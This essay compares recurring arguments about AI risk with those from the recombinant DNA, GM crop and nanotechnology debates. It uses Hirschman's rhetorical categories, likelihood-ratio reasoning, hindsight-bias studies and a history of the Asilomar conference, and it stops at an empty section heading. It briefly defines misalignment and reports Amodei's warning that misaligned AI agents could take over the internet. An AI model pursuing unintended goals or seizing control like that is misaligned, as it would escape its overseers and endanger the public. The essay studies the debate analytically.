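# Stock arguments in the AI risk debate, compared with those over recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology

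## Stock arguments about new technology

A stock argument about technology is one that people make about almost any powerful new technology. Supporters say that the technology is nothing new or that its benefits outweigh its risks, while opponents say that it starts a slippery slope or that nobody knows what it will do. The debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on these arguments, as did earlier debates over recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology.

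One of these arguments was made in nearly the same words some twenty years apart. In December 2004 Philip Bond, then US under-secretary of commerce, told a workshop at the reinsurance company Swiss Re that nanotechnology could eradicate diseases, feed the hungry and lengthen life, and that choosing to halt it could therefore only be unethical. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits" (Amodei, 2026). Both reason that a halt would be wrong because it would prolong great suffering that the technology will relieve. Amodei draws a weaker conclusion than Bond did, since his essay mainly asks AI companies to slow down.

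Reasoning of this sort is an argument template, a form of argument that people can apply to almost any new technology by changing the nouns. An instance is one use of a template, with a particular technology, mechanism and evidence filled in. Bond's instance named nanotechnology and listed hopes for it, among them that the blind would see and the deaf hear, but said little about how it would bring this about. Amodei's at least includes a date that readers can check. Two people can use the same template and reach conclusions that differ in truth, because the truth of each conclusion depends on what they filled in.

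### The four debates

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, which biologists learned to do in the early 1970s. Some began to voice concern in 1973, and in the summer of 1974 a group published an open letter asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments for fear of accidentally creating new diseases. Rogers (2023), who covered the events as a journalist, recalls in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* that 140 researchers then met for four days at Asilomar in California and approved safety guidelines in the final hours.

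A genetically modified (GM) crop is a crop plant to which scientists have added genes using laboratory methods. Farmers began growing GM crops on a large scale in the 1990s. The dispute over them was sharpest in Europe and covered food safety, wildlife and the power of seed companies.

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. The argument about it dates from 1986, when the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. The book led its readers to fear "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that would run out of control and consume the living world. By 2003, when the campaigning organisation ETC Group proposed a moratorium on making nanoparticles, critics were asking the more ordinary question of whether very small particles are toxic.

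The AI debate covers harms ranging from fraud and lost jobs to existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Many people who fear the largest harms expect them to come from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Others worry more about people building weapons with the help of AI that follows instructions. In March 2023, the signers of an open letter asked for a pause on the largest AI projects. Rogers compares that letter with the DNA letter of 1974.

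### Swierstra and Rip's inventory

In 2007 two Dutch scholars, Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, asked whether nanotechnology needed its own ethics and answered mostly no. They argued that the moral arguments about it were the ones people make about any new and emerging science and technology, and they called this repertoire NEST-ethics, after the initials. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, Swierstra (2013) still judged that every argument for or against nanotechnology had followed a familiar structure.

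"Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics" (Swierstra and Rip, 2007) starts from the observation that moral rules mostly work as routines that nobody notices. A new technology disturbs these routines. Once the contraceptive pill had separated sex from procreation, for example, people had to defend or give up rules they had previously taken for granted. Much of the resulting argument is about technology and morals in general, not the particular device. One dispute is whether people can steer a technology or it will arrive whatever they decide. Promoters often tell outsiders that it is a train nobody can stop, but among themselves they discuss how to avoid the mistakes of the last industry. Another dispute is whether the past gives reason for trust or caution. One side argues that ordinary people now live better than medieval kings did, the other that every technology has had side effects its inventors did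 not want.

People also disagree about whether morals will adapt to a new technology or decay under it. Those who expect adaptation cite test-tube babies, which some people regarded as monsters in 1978 and hardly anybody remarks on now. Dutch legislators built this expectation into their Embryo Act, which forbids creating embryos for research but provides for a review of the ban after five years in case moral opinion has changed. Those who expect decay make the slippery slope argument, or a spatial version of it, in which a device that is harmless in a hospital spreads to places where it does damage.

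The rest of the inventory concerns the technology itself, and Swierstra and Rip sort it by the moral standard each argument applies. Arguments from consequences usually come first. Proponents promise a benefit, and critics can reply that the promise is implausible, that the drawbacks outweigh the benefit, or that it is no benefit at all, as many deaf people said of cochlear implants. Critics tend to carry the burden of proof, whether or not anyone has decided that they should, because a promised benefit generally has a known customer, while a possible harm is speculative and further off, and would fall on people nobody can yet identify.

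Both supporters and opponents of new technologies argue from duties and rights. Opponents of miniature surveillance devices appeal to privacy, and supporters of new medicine appeal to the duty to relieve suffering. The same principle can also be used on both sides. Freedom of choice seems to permit parents to enhance their children by technical means, but if enough parents do so, the others lose any real freedom to refuse, since their own children must compete. Arguments from justice concern who gains. Critics typically warn that the gap between rich and poor countries will widen, while supporters hope that benefits will trickle down. Swierstra and Rip found that arguments from justice got only passing mention while a technology was still mostly a promise. The last kind of argument is about the good life, or what sort of people we want to be.

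### The order of play

Swierstra and Rip also noticed that these arguments provoke one another in a rough sequence. Promoters first announce a revolution, because they need money and allies. Critics reply that if the technology is so new, people are ignorant of its effects, which is worse than being uncertain about the size of a known risk. Promoters can hardly deny the novelty they have been advertising, so they play it down and present the technology as business as usual. They say that nanotechnology just makes things smaller and faster and that soot and diesel exhaust have always contained particles of that size, or that breeders were modifying animals long before anyone could splice a gene.

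Critics also reverse the argument from precedent, saying that if manufactured nanotubes are worrying, perhaps we should have worried more about exhaust fumes all along. Both sides come to know these arguments so well that promoters may treat someone who merely asks about side effects as an enemy, and so turn that person against them.

A promoter who tells investors that a technology is revolutionary and regulators that it is a routine improvement cannot be right both times, but the inconsistency does not show which description is false. Swierstra and Rip worked from examples, many of them from nanotechnology, and did not count how often debates follow this sequence.

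Two of the four debates fit the sequence badly. In 1974 the molecular biologists who stood to gain from the research raised the alarm themselves. In AI, Amodei predicts extraordinary benefits and warns of danger in the same essay, and some of the loudest dismissals come from politicians. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that President Trump and his allies dismiss the safety concerns of AI company leaders as overblown or self-serving. Some critics of the companies are suspicious for a different reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race and doubts that the industry should be left to police itself. When the promoter also raises the alarm, critics must choose between believing the warning and distrusting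 the person who gives it, a choice they don't face in the usual sequence.

### "Playing God" and "unnatural"

Arguments about the good life include the two best-known objections to biotechnology: that scientists are playing God, and that their products are unnatural. Neither depends on religious belief. Swierstra and Rip suggest that "God's creation" often stands for respecting what has evolved instead of treating living things as raw material. The myth of Frankenstein expresses much the same idea. Rogers recalls that during the recombinant DNA dispute, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned of "monsters" and asked whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". British opponents of GM food later spoke of "Frankenfood".

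Promoters may reply that God wants people to create, that human nature consists of making tools, or that nothing about right and wrong follows from what happens in nature. According to Swierstra and Rip, however, they usually avoid the objection by treating a belief in natural limits as a private opinion. They grant that the opinion is respectable but say it has no standing in public discussion, where only harms, benefits and rights count. Swierstra wrote in 2013 that, as a result, questions about the good life were treated as subjective and private. He roughly estimated that 99 per cent of public attention to nanotechnology went to toxicity and environmental effects.

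One argument for the relocation is that citizens disagree deeply about God and nature, and a law that binds all of them should rest on reasons that most of them can share. But promoters rarely keep their own picture of the good life out of their arguments. A world in which the blind see and nobody goes hungry is also a vision of how people should live, and Bond presented it as though it needed no defence.

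Such objections are also hard to check against events. The fact that nobody fell ill does not refute the view that moving genes between species is wrong. The record of later harm bears on the objection only where "unnatural" means "dangerous", and the two are hard to separate in practice. Rogers observed that in both the DNA and the AI debates a fairly specific worry among researchers quickly became a proxy for political, social and even spiritual ones. In the AI debate, sceptics have also used the Frankenstein myth against people worried about AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Frankenstein complex" among their insults.

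### Hirschman's three arguments against reform

Arguments about a technology soon become arguments about rules for it, which have their own templates. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) studied the opposition to civil rights, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. He found that opponents of a popular goal seldom attack the goal itself. They endorse it, sincerely or not, and then attack, in one of three ways, the measure meant to achieve it.

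Perversity is the claim that a measure will produce the opposite of what its backers want, not just that it will fall short or have side effects. Amodei makes a perversity argument when he writes that refusing to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", so that a refusal meant to reduce danger would increase it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article, argues more generally that legislation passed in fear of new technology entrenches incumbent firms and suppresses experiment.

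Futility is the claim that a measure will make only superficial changes. Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory would not achieve much, since it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. The quotation comes third-hand from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name. Hirschman remarked that one critic can hardly call the same reform both futile and perverse. Anthropic and its head avoid this contradiction because they are discussing different measures, a halt by one company and a refusal to build at all.

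Jeopardy is the claim that a measure, though perhaps desirable in itself, would endanger something already achieved. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes US House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", with consequences for the security of every American family. This stretches Hirschman's definition a little, because he had in mind a new reform that endangers an older one, and a technological lead is not a reform. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) uses a looser sense, danger to any other goal or value, which covers Johnson's argument.

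Hirschman thought reformers had their own counterparts to these arguments, which he later described in The American Prospect, a US political magazine. Reformers answer perversity by saying that disaster is coming unless we act at once, futility by saying that history is moving their way, and jeopardy by saying that all good reforms support one another. He advised them to use all three sparingly and thought the threat of disaster, which he called a kind of blackmail, was the easiest to give up.

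That advice transfers poorly to AI. Hirschman was thinking of people who used the prospect of revolution to argue for redistribution, which they could also have defended as just in itself. When Amodei warns, in a passage that Downes quotes, that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet, the disaster is the whole reason for the policy. Whether his warning is blackmail depends on how likely the event is. Hirschman himself noted that imagining a perverse effect is very little evidence of how often it will occur, and the same is true of imagining a catastrophe. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* concludes much the same about his original three arguments, finding that evidence sometimes supports them but that they are often "evidence-free speculations".

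### Catalogues of scepticism about AI

Researchers who worry about AI have compiled lists of the objections they meet. In 2021 Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, listed thirty-five and sorted them into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety work, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. They include "too far" in the future, "we can always just turn it off" and "let the smarter beings win". Some, such as the last, have no obvious parallel in the debate over GM crops, but the objections about priorities could be raised in a debate about almost anything.

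*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a later and longer survey, separates denial, which dismisses the danger altogether, from scepticism, which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. It groups the objections under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", for the view that the danger is too distant to matter, and "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". Further headings cover claims that other problems deserve priority and claims that some feared capability is impossible.

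Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no place for a correct objection. Their own replies are often stock arguments too. When sceptics say that some capability is impossible, they reply that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. That is true, but an enthusiast could say the same about a machine that never gets built. The surveys are good evidence of what sceptics say but weak evidence that sceptics are wrong. The stock arguments of people alarmed about AI appear in them mainly as rebuttals.

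### Templates and their mirror images

A speaker's party is a poor guide to which stock arguments they will use. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, reports that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon spoke at the same conference for a more human approach to AI, while Trump called the doomsday fears a "hoax", a word he had earlier used for climate change. What a speaker wants done about the technology seems to matter more. Nearly every stock argument also has a counterpart that the other side can use just as easily.

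| Template | Who typically uses it | Mirror image on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| "It is nothing new" | Promoters, once critics have seized on the talk of revolution | "It is so new that nobody knows what it will do" |
| "It is too speculative" | Promoters, about feared harms; critics, about promised benefits | "If we wait for proof, it will be too late" |
| "The benefits outweigh the risks" | Promoters and the officials who fund them | "No benefit is worth a risk of this size" |
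| "It starts a slippery slope" | Critics of the technology; opponents of regulation, about the first rule | "People will get used to it, as they always have" |
| "It cannot be stopped" | Developers and governments that see themselves in a race | "People make it, so people can steer it" |
| "We can stop it later" | Promoters who want to proceed now | "Once it has spread, nobody can call it back" |
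| "People have worried before" | Promoters, and sceptics about AI risk | "Experts have reassured us before, and were wrong" |
| "It is a distraction" | Critics who care most about present harms | "Present troubles distract from the larger danger" |
| "Look who is saying it" | All sides | The same argument, aimed at the other side's interests |

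## How to test whether a stock argument tracks the truth

One side says "it is too speculative" and the other says "if we wait for proof, it will be too late." Either remark is evidence for its conclusion only if it tracks the truth, meaning that people make it more often, or win with it more often, when the conclusion is true than when it is false.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures whether a stock argument tracks the truth. It is how often people make the argument when the danger is real, divided by how often they make it when the danger is not real. A reassuring argument that tracks the truth has a ratio well below 1, because people make it much more often when the danger is not real. An alarmed argument that tracks the truth has a ratio well above 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, people make the argument equally often either way, and a listener learns nothing about the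 danger from hearing it.

Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, use the same likelihood ratio to measure the strength of arguments in computer simulations of debate. A listener can then use Bayes' rule to work out how far to change their mind. The odds after hearing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio (*Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, 2022).

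Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 warnings about new technologies are sound, and that critics call 80 per cent of the sound warnings and 85 per cent of the unsound ones "too speculative". On average, they will say this of 24 sound warnings and 59.5 unsound ones, so the objection lowers the chance that a warning is sound only from 30 per cent to about 29. The change is small because the two rates are close (0.80 divided by 0.85 is 0.94). Critics who make the objection are right 71 per cent of the time, but they would be right 70 per cent of the time if they picked warnings at random.

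Now suppose critics have a more specific objection, such as that the feared organism cannot survive outside the laboratory, and raise it against 20 per cent of the sound warnings and 60 per cent of the unsound ones. The objection is then raised against 6 sound warnings and 42 unsound ones, so the chance of danger when it is raised falls to 6 in 48, or 12.5 per cent. The table adds an argument used by those raising the alarm, also with invented figures.

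| Argument | Said of sound warnings | Said of unsound warnings | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger if someone says it | Chance of danger if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is too speculative" | 80% | 85% | 0.94 | 29% | 36% |
| A specific objection | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 12.5% | 46% |
| "If we wait for proof, it will be too late" | 85% | 80% | 1.06 | 31% | 24% |

The last column shows that critics' silence can also be evidence. If they have had every chance to raise the specific objection and have not, the chance of danger rises from 30 to 46 per cent.

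An argument can therefore be usually right without tracking the truth. In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander described a security guard who hears noises at night. The noise is nearly always the wind, so the guard stops checking and is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be right as often. The guard says "wind" whether or not there are robbers, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A person who warns against every new technology has the same ratio but is right less often. Alexander also pointed out that several experts who privately rely on the same rule of thumb look like several pieces of evidence. In the invented example, a listener who treated ten repetitions of "too speculative" as independent would lower their estimate of the chance of danger from 30 per cent to 19, when the right figure might still be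 29.

Calculating real percentages would require a fair sample of past warnings, and people who cite past cases seldom draw one. In Astral Codex Ten in 2024, Alexander compared them to someone who argues that Russia will win a war because it has good tanks. If a war has a hundred such aspects and the speaker was looking for points in Russia's favour, the remark shows only that Russia leads on at least one, which the listener could have guessed. Likewise, someone who sets out to find a false alarm or an ignored warning will find one, however rare they are. With only a handful of well-documented debates, nobody can calculate the ratio precisely, but we can still ask whether a speaker would have made each argument even if its conclusion were false.

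### Why the filling matters

A speaker can usually use a template whether or not its conclusion is true, because anyone can call fears of a technology speculative without knowing anything about it. An instance includes a mechanism or a measurement, which is harder to find when the claim is false. In *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) examined three forms of argument that textbooks call fallacies, including the slippery slope and the argument from ignorance, and found that each has the same structure as arguments that people widely accept. They concluded that the bad examples fail because of their content. They extended the theory in *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007).

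For example, the argument from ignorance "There is no evidence that this additive is toxic" is strong if fifty good trials have tested for toxicity and worthless if nobody has run one. After those trials, the speaker could hardly make the same claim about a toxic additive. Assaad and colleagues give an extreme example of a reply that has the form of a counterargument but is irrelevant: someone says that a book is in the library, and another person denies it because the moon is made of cheese.

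The dispute over recombinant DNA contained both sorts. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that scientists often called the fears "speculative". One of them, Bernard Davis, argued instead that new combinations of genes should put an organism at a disadvantage in natural selection, so it would not spread among the public. Other biologists could check that against what they knew of laboratory mutants, which were mostly weak.

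A detailed argument can still be false, since a speaker can invent a mechanism. A precise falsehood may also persuade more people than a vague one. The ratio in the example is low only if critics find the specific objection harder to raise when the danger is real, and that is true only if somebody checks the objection.

### Arguments that prove too much

People can test a stock argument without statistics by asking whether it would have dismissed a danger that everyone now accepts. If it would, it proves too much. *Proving Too Much* (2013), a post on Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, gives the example of someone who says you cannot be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By that reasoning, you could not disbelieve in Bigfoot either.

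People could once have defended both tobacco and leaded petrol by saying "nobody has proved that it harms anyone". The test also applies to arguments for alarm. "Nobody can know the long-term effects" would have applied to the first test-tube babies, who have since reached middle age. An argument that applies equally well to disasters and successes has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is little evidence either way.

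The charge that an argument proves too much is more or less serious depending on what the argument was meant to establish. Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* distinguishes three meanings of the charge: that a premise must be false, that the conclusion does not follow, or that the premises give only inconclusive support. His examples include the medieval argument that God must exist because he is the greatest conceivable being. Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. Stock arguments about technology are seldom offered as proofs, so the charge usually means that they are inconclusive. A single counterexample, such as leaded petrol, refutes the claim that unproven fears are always groundless, but not the claim that most are.

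Commenters on Alexander's post pointed out that the charge shows that something is wrong without showing what. But the speaker still has to name a difference between the cases. Someone who answers that lead was already a known poison, while the new additive breaks down harmlessly in the body, has replaced the stock argument with a specific one that others can check.

### What hindsight cannot show

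The test requires someone to sort past warnings into sound and unsound. The obvious method, checking whether the harm happened, can mislead.

Judging a warning by what happened is difficult because precaution may have prevented the harm. If people heed a warning and their measures work, the warning looks foolish. Counting it as unsound then makes every argument used against it look better than it was. Grace asked whether the safety rules from Asilomar would have worked if recombinant DNA had been dangerous, and found it hard to say. The biologists relied partly on disabled strains of the gut bacterium E. coli that were supposed to die outside the laboratory, but the Harvard geneticist George Church and others later showed that such strains could survive on what spills out of broken wild bacteria. The value of a partial precaution also depends on the size of the harm. Grace imagines organisms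 escaping about once a month and rules that halve the risk. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the rules halve the problem, but if it destroys civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month.

Sometimes the record does settle the matter, because people relaxed the precautions or never took them. The American authorities loosened the recombinant DNA rules as evidence came in. By 2015 the rules constrained very little and the feared epidemics still had not come, so precaution is a poor explanation for their absence. For cases where the precautions are still in place, David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, suggested to Grace that the only serious method might be to write out specific scenarios and ask whether particular safeguards would have stopped each one.

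It may also be too early to tell whether a warning was right, because the effects of a slow poison or a gradual loss of political freedom can take decades to show. If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the historical record of such warnings can contain only false alarms and open questions, however large the danger was.

Sometimes the feared harm doesn't arrive but a different one does. Asilomar dealt with accidents and deliberately left out weapons. Accidents turned out to be very unlikely, but after the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that Soviet researchers had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer biological weapons. Someone who judges the warnings only by accidents will miss the weapons, while someone who counts any harm from the technology will find nearly every warning sound, since nearly every technology has harmed someone.

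### Hindsight bias

Even a judge who knows exactly what happened will find it hard to work out what people could have foreseen. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, described three experiments on this with students in Israel. In the first, they read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. The other four groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened, a different outcome for each group, so three of the four read something false.

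Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, which gave 24 comparisons, and in all 24 the students rated an outcome as more probable if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. In one version, students who did not know the result gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory, while those told that the British had won gave them 57 per cent. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38 per cent chance, compared with 21 per cent among students who were not told a result. Belief in an outcome also changed which facts the students thought important. Those who believed that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses.

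In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed what other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Knowing the outcome raised these guesses by 8.7 points. Students could not set aside what they knew, whether they were answering for themselves or guessing others' answers.

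Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), is reported in nearly the same words and may rest on the same sample. The size of the bias in short written vignettes is therefore uncertain. The evidence that the bias exists is broader. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have also found it in real settings such as clinical diagnosis and the courts.

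According to the same article, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. The best evidence of what was foreseeable is what people wrote before they knew the result. Later recollections, including those of the scientists who took part, are much weaker evidence.

A related bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment on this bias in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Because of it, a regulator who made a lucky guess can look wiser than one who reasoned well but was unlucky.

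### Real problems and real risks

Grace deals with this by separating two questions about Asilomar. The first is whether the problems were real, and they were not, because the accidental hazards turned out to be close to non-existent. The second is whether the risks were real, which depends on what it was reasonable to believe in 1975. Grace found the answer to that ambiguous. Paul Berg, who chaired the committee that called for the moratorium, later said that they had overestimated the risks but had no data and were right to be prudent. Many of his colleagues have said that they should have known better. Grace tentatively sides with the worried scientists because most of the relevant experts in 1975 seem to have thought the concern worth acting on. That is modest support, since experts can share a mistake, but their judgment predates the outcome.

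The two questions can have different answers because a warning need not be a prediction. Berg recalled that most of the committee privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk". If one scientist puts the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent, another puts it at 1 per cent, and no disaster occurs, the likelihood ratio between them is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. A listener who had trusted them equally should now favour the calmer one by 51 to 49. It would take about 56 independent cases like this without a disaster to favour the calmer scientist by ten to one, whereas a single disaster would favour the worried one by five to one.

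The absence of a disaster is stronger evidence against a confident warning. Someone who said disaster was 90 per cent likely left only a 10 per cent chance that it wouldn't happen. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours a person who thought disaster very unlikely by almost ten to one. How much a failed warning should count against its author depends on how confident the author was, which many warnings don't state.

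### Four verdicts

Comparing the debates requires deciding whether each feared problem was real. Whether the fear was reasonable is a separate question, which depends on the evidence available when people voiced it.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The harm happened much as the warning described it, or good evidence shows that only precautions stopped it |
| Not borne out | People have used the technology widely enough and for long enough that the harm should have appeared, it has not, and precautions do not explain why |
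| Borne out in another form | The technology did the kind of harm that people feared, but by a different route or on a different scale |
| Unresolved | Too little time has passed, too few people have used the technology, or the evidence is in serious dispute |

Each verdict applies to a single fear, so one technology can receive all four. The verdicts also apply to promises. If a promised cure never arrives, the promise was not borne out. The verdict "in another form" needs a limit, or any warning could count as borne out. If people feared that a crop would poison those who ate it, a rise in the price of seed does not bear out that fear in any form.

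Anyone judging a stock argument also has to state the original fear accurately before checking whether it came true. In his 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies to people who cite old worries about coffee as a reason not to worry about AI. He notes in a footnote that kings and queens worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and that meetings there did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. The fear about the meetings was therefore borne out, although the fear about the drink was not.

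The likelihood ratio can only be calculated from settled fears, so it is biased however those fears are judged. Fears of sudden harm are settled quickly, while fears of slow or very rare harm stay unsettled for decades. Sudden dangers are therefore overrepresented among the settled cases, and an argument that did well on those may do worse on the unsettled ones.

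## Recombinant DNA: the fears and the outcome

The recombinant DNA debate has the most complete record of the four. Biologists wrote down their fears in the early 1970s, when they had done few of the experiments, and they have now used the technique for more than fifty years. Most of the fears concerned accidents, and a serious accident would probably be known by now.

### The experiment that Berg put off

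In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was learning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg mainly wanted to know whether the virus could carry a bacterial gene into mammalian cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz was preparing to put viral genes into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy them as it multiplied. She hoped to use the copies to study how the virus makes cells cancerous (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

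E. coli also lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, her instructor, Robert Pollack, saw that ordinary bacteria might spread a cancer gene from person to person. He telephoned Berg on 28 June 1971 to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes Pollack's later description of the moment as a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg at first dismissed the worry, but he consulted colleagues. That autumn he put off the part of the work that would have moved SV40 genes into E. coli, and he never resumed it.

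Some reassuring evidence about SV40 already existed. Manufacturers had grown polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and in the late 1950s some batches contained the virus. In January 1973 about 100 researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre to discuss tumour viruses. They reviewed what was known about several million people who had received contaminated vaccine and found no sign that the rate or type of cancer had changed. But a single dose of a virus differs from gut bacteria that keep copying its genes, so these data did not resolve Pollack's concern.

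### The moratorium and the vote

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a scientific meeting about an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Joining genes had taken rare skill, but now almost any laboratory could do it. The scientists present voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

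In July 1974 Berg's committee published its letter, which asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a new host. It also asked them to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied, so the pause is a standard example in arguments over whether anyone can halt a technology.

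The larger Asilomar conference of February 1975 had to decide what should replace the moratorium. One working group proposed an elaborate ranking of experiments by danger. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, demanded to know which of the group's members had ever handled organisms that could cause one. They admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without the group's restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

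On the last evening, lawyers explained to the scientists how courts might hold them liable for an accident. The next morning the scientists approved the organisers' draft statement, with only four or five votes against. Under it, most research would resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger, but a few experiments would remain off limits. The precautions included physical containment, which meant safer laboratories and habits, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

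### The guidelines and the dispute in Cambridge

The day after the conference ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976. Laboratories had to follow them to receive NIH funding, while private companies followed them voluntarily. Compliance was good but not perfect. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

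In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own ban, then appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. In 1977 the board allowed the work under the NIH guidelines with a few local additions. Residents with no careers at stake had reached nearly the same position as the molecular biologists. That counts against the suspicion that the scientists allowed the research only because it was their own, although the board depended on scientists for much of its information.

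The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. It has since revised them many times. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that it has tightened some parts and extended the rules to synthetic DNA.

### What changed minds

Minds changed first because of what biologists already knew about the bacterium most laboratories used, a strain of E. coli called K-12. It came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. On the first day at Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass its added genes to other gut bacteria. The working group's report contained similar calculations, but according to Fredrickson the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists reexamined the question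 and concluded that there was no serious risk of turning K-12 into a dangerous gut germ.

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH tested Pollack's scenario directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice and can give them tumours, so that the mice would show whether bacteria could deliver a working tumour virus to an animal. They first measured how infectious the virus's DNA was by itself, and reported the results in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979). Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus, but a thousandth of a microgram or less was still typically enough to infect them. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times that dose, did not become infected.

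The group then put the complete polyoma genome into a disabled strain of E. coli and gave mice the live bacteria, some by mouth and some by injection. None of the mice became infected. The test was severe because the researchers had picked a virus and an animal that strongly favored the feared outcome. But they tested only one virus in one species, and they looked for infection over weeks, not cancer over decades. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, thought the few risk experiments sponsored by the NIH left some core questions open. The results appeared in print in March 1979, a few months after the first large relaxation of the rules, so the experiments strengthened a change of opinion that had already begun.

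Another discovery, unknown to anyone at Asilomar, made the fears about animal DNA less plausible. Berg and Singer describe how biologists were surprised to find that the genes of humans and other vertebrates contain long interruptions, which a cell must edit out before it can use the gene. Bacteria have few such interruptions and cannot edit out those in animal genes, so most animal genes copied straight into E. coli would produce nothing useful or harmful.

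In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that biologists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. But the disabled strains had proved able to survive outside the laboratory, so one of the main safeguards would have given less protection than planned if the organisms had been dangerous. This also makes it harder to credit the safeguards with the good outcome.

### Cellulose and drug resistance

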